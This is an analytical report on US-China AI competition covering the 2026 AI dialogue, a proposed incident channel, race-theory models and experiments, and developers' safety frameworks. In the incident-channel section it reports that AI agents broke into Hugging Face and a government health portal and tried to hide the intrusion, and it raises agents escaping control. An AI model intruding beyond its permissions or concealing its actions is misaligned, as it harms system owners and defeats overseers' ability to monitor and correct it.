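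The evidence about Nvidia is much weaker. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after The New York Times reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to him of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, according to Nvidia, its board had no reason to believe the relationship had compromised company secrets or national security. The suspicion is unproven, but it has influenced the politics of chip controls because Washington announced its rule on rented chips during the scandal.

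Researchers who change jobs can legally take a lot of knowledge with them. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. People in his position can't take files, but they remember which ideas worked and which experiments failed, and developers almost never publish the failed experiments. This knowledge could save a new employer many expensive training runs, though it loses value as methods change.

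Chinese laboratories seem to depend on such returnees less than many Americans assume. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had been at an American institution. Stricter American visa rules would therefore not have kept most of these researchers from learning their skills.

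The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might disclose confidential information, or that Washington might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believe it did with Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in Canada in 2018. Travel was not banned, but those who went had to report their plans and brief the authorities when they returned. Beijing would also learn from these briefings what its experts had heard from American colleagues.

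The policy deprives both countries of information. Researchers who meet at conferences get a sense of what their rivals think is possible and what worries them, some of which never appears in papers. With fewer such meetings, each government has to rely more on spies and formal talks.

### The dialogue announced in September

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The White House released the details on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater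 Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| What happened | The countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
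| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The two texts are very similar, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not refer to machines that far exceed human ability. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. However, the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept the old one.

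China's Commerce Ministry gave more details the following Monday, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They held a first session during trade negotiations between 20 and 23 September, and the next was due before the end of November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, instead described the November talks as the first. The ministry's version is more likely to be right, because both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange.

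Bessent and He are also their countries' chief trade negotiators, and the dialogue is part of the same set of talks as tariffs. Its leaders are therefore senior and meet often, but a dispute over chips or rare earths could easily delay discussions about safety.

According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that escape control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. On 10 November he said in New York that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. If they did, each government would learn which dangers the other looks for, and possibly how well it can detect them.

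Trump had asked for much less before the September summit. He wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Both leaders could sign a promise to exchange views without settling this difference.

### What an incident channel would carry

The incident channel could be more useful than general talks if it works. When an AI agent accidentally breaks into a foreign computer, the intrusion may look exactly like an attack by the agent's home country. Chen's essay shows that China's security ministry is already thinking about automated attacks from American models. A quick message from Washington that an experiment had gone wrong might prevent Beijing from retaliating, if Beijing believed it.

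For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several American specialists in October what such a message might contain. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under his threshold, the Hugging Face break-in might not have required a message.

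Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials could learn about an accident from the newspapers or from the other country. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold and appoint technical staff to run the channel.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle. If Washington told Beijing that an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment, it would reveal that the model existed, what it could do and how its developer had failed to contain it. Each side would therefore be tempted to report late or vaguely. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if it protects sensitive information well enough. A very short message that gave the affected system and the time, but not the model's design, would avoid some of the problem.

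Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, believes September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough to the American AI frontier to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official account also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip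 row*, which appeared before the United States had published its own account.

Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview he extended the promise to "any military decisions", which would cover far more, including a drone's choice of target. Neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The evidence for the agreement is therefore Bessent's own description, which Xinhua's broader sentence about human control only partly supports. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House said in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

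The incident channel had not advanced much either. In September both governments had promised to establish it. At the time of the summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it, and that its scope and operation were still unclear.

Washington could count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange due by November. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and he sat beside Trump when it began. But by the end of November, neither government appears to have announced a separate session led by Bessent and He. China's Commerce Ministry had disclosed the first AI session within days, and in November it announced other meetings with the Americans just as promptly. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), for instance,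 relayed the ministry's notice of agricultural talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, issued the day after they ended. A second AI session may have taken place in private, but since the ministry announced none, the leaders' conversation was more likely the only exchange in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

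## What race theory says about rivalry, information and safety

If Washington and Beijing exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models, as Bessent expects, each will learn more about what the other can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge can make both sides less careful rather than more. Its short mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI is still a common starting point for work on the subject.

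### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the loser took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

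Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the trailing team. The trailing team is indifferent when

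*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*)

and therefore the leader's safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

This matches the paper's result. At any higher level of safety, the trailing team would gain by overtaking the leader, and the leader has no reason to choose a lower one.

When enmity (*e*) is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.2 raises the safety level to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. The leader can take full precautions only if its lead reaches 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2.

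In the model, the leader chooses less safety when its lead is narrow or its enmity toward its rival (*e*) is high. A politician who persuades developers that the other country's success would be a catastrophe raises *e*, which makes the race more dangerous even if the technology stays the same. The percentages above are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's lead or enmity in the model's units.

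### When knowing more raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, while with a small µ a weak team can win by cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
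|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of µ. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. The chance of a close race is inversely proportional to µ itself, so it falls more slowly as µ rises, and in the third row openness is nearly three times as dangerous as secrecy.

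In the last row, openness is safer than secrecy. With less enmity, the leader needs a smaller lead to take full precautions, so knowing the gap lets it be careful more often.

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this state, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Leaderboards have since given developers a good idea of where they stand.

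A leader's mistaken beliefs about the gap can also affect how many precautions it takes. In Ihle's comparison, open models' lag appeared about half as long on public benchmarks as on private ones. An American leader that trusted the public figure would, by the formula, take about half the precautions it could take and still stay ahead. A test that corrects an overestimate of Chinese progress could therefore make the leader more careful, whatever the tester's political motives.

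### How certain the better team is to win

The highest score always wins in this model, which is unrealistic because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two sides' capabilities minus their safety, side 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

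This is the same curve that Epoch AI and CAISI use for test scores. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10 and more than 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners brings little advantage when luck decides the outcome. Decisiveness also affects whether disclosure helps. In the researchers' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, making capabilities public lowers the risk when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and raises it above that. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. High decisiveness alone doesn't make disclosure harmful, though. In the last row of the table, openness is safer than secrecy even though the better score always wins.

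Disclosure is most dangerous when it reveals that two hostile rivals are almost level and a small advantage will settle the race. It helps when it reveals a wide gap, because the trailing side may then give up racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. Its result is similar, in that a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids using risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

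Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the rush. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, even though it knew it had been ahead, so ignorance can't fully explain the buildup. They use the space race to illustrate the opposite danger, that information can speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed openly that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up a satellite project it had not treated as urgent.

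It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology refines an existing one, as most new language models do. But the lead among Chinese developers kept changing in the summer of 2026, which suggests that a small advantage does little to decide who wins.

### People playing at an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth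 £2, but the winner could lose everything earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of Unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

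The size of the prize may explain why the higher risk made no difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins. It carries a risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group, and raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 100 in both. But if both players choose Unsafe every round, each expects only 27 units in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

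The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the regression they had planned in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. Participants who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both sides had just played Safe, and even that was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The experiment also had no comparison group without rivals, so the results can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices.

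War games come closer to real politics but give researchers less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to 12 players, who played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training for such work.

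Companies in the game generally raced one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They usually sided with their own country, and the losing bloc sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good endings almost always required cooperation, which usually happened only when governments imposed it.

The game's rules produced some of this. Its designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so slow governments in the game are weak evidence that real ones will be slow. The three people who ran the sessions also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred. The sessions are better evidence of what informed people can imagine happening than of how likely it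 is.

### Do weaker rules buy a lead?

Governments can change the race by setting minimum precautions or by removing them. Vice President JD Vance warned at the 2025 Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disagrees in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts national security as the goal and argues that dropping safety rules would serve it only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow developers, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

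Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages can mislead, but Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months also suggests that leads are short. American developers kept improving, though, so the United States stayed ahead even as each advantage disappeared.

If American developers all dropped a four-week safety test, their models would come out four weeks earlier, and the Chinese lag might grow from seven months to eight. It would not keep growing, because developers can drop a test only once. If Chinese developers dropped a test of the same length, the gain would vanish and both countries' models would be less safe. Such a gain matters more if AI takes over most AI research and small leads start to compound.

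Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. He points to companies that say clear rules help them plan, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness, is about environmental regulation. But a pollution limit that a factory has years to meet is very different from a test that delays a launch by a month when rivals release models every few weeks.

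His argument about security is stronger. A model that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons can endanger the country that built it, and so can a system that its developers can't control. A lead over China offers little protection against these dangers.

Supporters of racing, such as Altman and Amodei, reply that a slower country may lose its say over how the technology is used. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the main alternative, an international safety treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him as calling the hope of such a treaty "fanciful".

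This reply has some force, because if the best models were Chinese and closed, CAISI could not count on the special access that American developers give it. But that is a reason to stay near the frontier, which a country can do without giving up a month of testing. *Against racing to AGI* adds that it isn't obvious the winner would gain decisive power over everyone else, and that fear of a dominant rival is just as good a reason to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States might also lose a race it had helped to start.

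### How well the assumptions fit

Rivals in today's market sell competing models side by side, which doesn't fit the assumption of a single winner. Players of Intelligence Rising also often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. When there can be several winners, developers lose less by coming second, which should make them more careful. But more than one side can then cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, the risk went up, because each side received only part of the benefit of its own caution.

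There is no single finish line either. A developer that loses one round can come back a few weeks later, so it gains less by skipping a test than it would in the 2013 model. Repeated rounds also let rivals respond to each other, and if real developers copy one another as the volunteers did, caution could spread as easily as recklessness. The race would have a finish line again if one developer's AI began to improve itself much faster than anyone else could follow.

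Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down. A company that protects its weights from thieves reduces the risk of misuse and also keeps its lead. Theft of weights or methods was among the most common events in the war games. Customers will also pay for a model that reliably follows instructions. The assumption that safety slows development fits pre-release testing much better, because a thorough test takes time and fixing a serious problem takes more.

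The least realistic assumption is that there are two unified players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a US-China race, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When enmity is 1, µ is 2 and capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%.

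Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. These findings are a reason to worry about China's many developers, who share a limited supply of chips, as well as about the American leaders.

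In the 2013 formula, the leader's safety depends on the gap to its closest rival, which for a leading American developer is usually another American company. The formula can be extended to rivals with different levels of enmity. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1. The leader could keep a safety level of 0.3 if it faced only the Chinese rival, but the domestic rival limits it to 0.2. It would have to cut its safety level to 0.2 even if the Chinese rival left the race.

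## What safety policies and release rules say about rivals

In the 2013 race model, a leader with a close rival must cut its precautions or lose. Developers have written what they may do if a competitor is less careful into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which tests and protections a model needs before release. These clauses are useful evidence even if nobody has invoked them, because the companies drafted them when they had no particular launch to defend.

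### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

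The clause on rivals comes under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The full text is slightly broader than OpenAI's announcement of the policy, which mentioned only rivals that release such a system, not those that build one.

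The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same answer in ChatGPT mainly inconveniences honest researchers. But the argument holds only if the two models are about equally capable, and "High" covers a wide range. A rival's model near the bottom of that range does little to justify loosening the safeguards on a much stronger one. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, though OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

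Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers each loosen their safeguards and add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each could call its own contribution negligible, but together they would add five points. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than a rival requires little if the rival has published its model's weights, because users can remove that model's refusals.

Open-weight models are also the easiest to test for missing safeguards, so OpenAI could invoke the clause most easily against a Chinese developer. It would need evidence like the British and American finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, Kimi K3 may not have reached High. One way to reach that level is to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and K3's one full success was against a weakly defended network.

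OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly when this changes the group's judgement. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the marginal-risk clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. The clause's conditions make it stricter than permission to copy a careless rival. Its main weakness is that no outsider has to agree that OpenAI has met those conditions.

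### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and security during training but did not mention the clause on rivals. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for its new practices. It does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November, so the 2025 clause probably still applies.

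In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework. That framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can argue that it met this requirement, because it described Astra's safeguards in the September post. But readers now have to piece together OpenAI's rules from the framework and a series of later posts.

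### When Anthropic promises to wait

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help design new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, but it recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past. Anthropic therefore openly accepts that it may release models with less protection than it considers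 necessary across the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if its arrival coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that AI probably caused.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay its own model until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

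Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race models. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but it doesn't commit to one.

The promises in Anthropic's policy also depend on information about competitors that the company may not have. A rival could be using an unreleased model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so it would be hard to get clear evidence that nobody else is close. The policy also doesn't define a "significant" lead. If Anthropic underestimates its lead over China, it could conclude that it has no duty to wait even though it has time to do so.

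Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

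In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke its word by abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

Anthropic is right that if one company pauses, a less careful one could take the lead. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, and a promise that lapses under competition gives little protection when competition is strongest. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, though, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that such insiders did not significantly affect the risk at that level of capability.

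Under the new policy, if Anthropic builds a highly capable model and leaves important information out of its public risk report, at least one independent reviewer must see the fuller version and publish an assessment. Reviewers can criticise a release but cannot stop it. Anthropic chooses them with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

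### Google, Meta and xAI

Google went further than OpenAI in making its precautions depend on competitors. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't commit to announcing a change or remaining safer than the rival.

In the framework it published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" has a similar effect to OpenAI's clause, because Meta's model may no longer meet that condition if a competitor has already released one that enables the same attack.

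xAI used numerical limits in its August 2025 framework. One was that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, for example about biological weapons. A fixed limit doesn't loosen when a rival is careless, but xAI can still change it, and one answer in 20 is a lot when the subject is weapons.

### What Chinese developers must do before a public launch

China's main rules apply to services, not models. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion, which includes most general chatbots. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a developer can train and use a powerful model privately without this registration. Publishing weights alone does not clearly count as a public service either, although Chinese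 developers usually offer an app as well.

The assessment is mostly about content. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that list 31 risks, including political content that conflicts with "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A 2025 national standard is based on these requirements. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

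These limits suit offensive or politically forbidden answers, where a few failures do limited damage. They are too lenient for weapons instructions, because a model could pass while answering one forbidden question in 20. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network without human help. China has stricter legal requirements before a public launch than the United States, but they do little to reveal the dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their frameworks.

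Officials have started to pay more attention to those dangers. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But it is guidance for regulators and companies, and doesn't set a capability level at which a developer must stop.

Industry commitments are also voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to test their models for safety and be more open about risks. Zhipu had also signed an international agreement in Seoul that May, as had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to set risk limits and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits.

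The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which sets yellow and red lines, is the closest Chinese equivalent to the American policies. The two organizations recommend it to developers but cannot impose it. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published comparable frameworks, so there was no Chinese clause on rivals to compare with OpenAI's. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the two companies would be more or less willing than US developers to lower their precautions under pressure.

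### Talks about keeping Chinese models at home

In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's top AI models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing the limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, they could cover closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed punishing theft or leaks of AI technology under national security law, and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

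A company can limit foreign access to a closed model, though imperfectly, by blocking foreign accounts, but to limit access to the strongest open-weight models, Beijing would have to stop developers from publishing them. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, who expects China will have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous.

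No public ban appears to have followed. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model eight days after the report, and DeepSeek and Moonshot released more weights in the autumn. Z.ai, which had taken part in the talks, continued to release open models. Alibaba did keep Qwen4-Max closed, but probably for commercial reasons. The government may have given companies private instructions, or dropped the idea because open models help Chinese technology spread abroad.

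### Washington's orders and the voluntary accord

The United States acted more directly by banning foreign users from Fable and Mythos in June. Anthropic could not immediately verify where its users were, so the models went offline worldwide. The government eased the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In July, Mythos was still available only to selected US organisations, according to Outlook India.

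Officials also asked OpenAI to give selected partners a preview of GPT-5.6 for evaluation, The News International reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. These cases show that the US government can delay even a leading American model while Chinese competitors are catching up. The restrictions were also hard to predict, because developers had no published general standard for which models would face them.

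The administration chose a looser approach in September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

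OpenAI has since cited the accord as one reason for letting four outside organisations examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal material such as unfinished models and training data, far more than a rival or customer gets. METR, which evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also faced other pressure, because its agents had broken into outside systems and California sued it in November over such incidents.

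### Which rules bind

The most relevant American law is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to break its commitments quietly, but does not prevent it from weakening them openly.

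OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal obligations in separate documents from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers its duties under Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause on rivals, remains the company's own policy. Anthropic likewise describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

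| Rule | Legally binding? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, for the largest developers | State legislature |
| US orders on particular models | Yes, while in force | US administration |
| White House accord | No | The signatories |
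| Chinese registration and security assessment | Yes, for public services in China | Chinese authorities |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | The official bodies that issue it |
| Chinese industry commitments | No | The companies |

### A proposal for common limits

OpenAI now wants rules that would apply to its competitors too. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said its September pause in training had hurt its competitive position, and argued that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. Dario Amodei had published his own proposals for legislation on the pace of AI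 development a few hours earlier.

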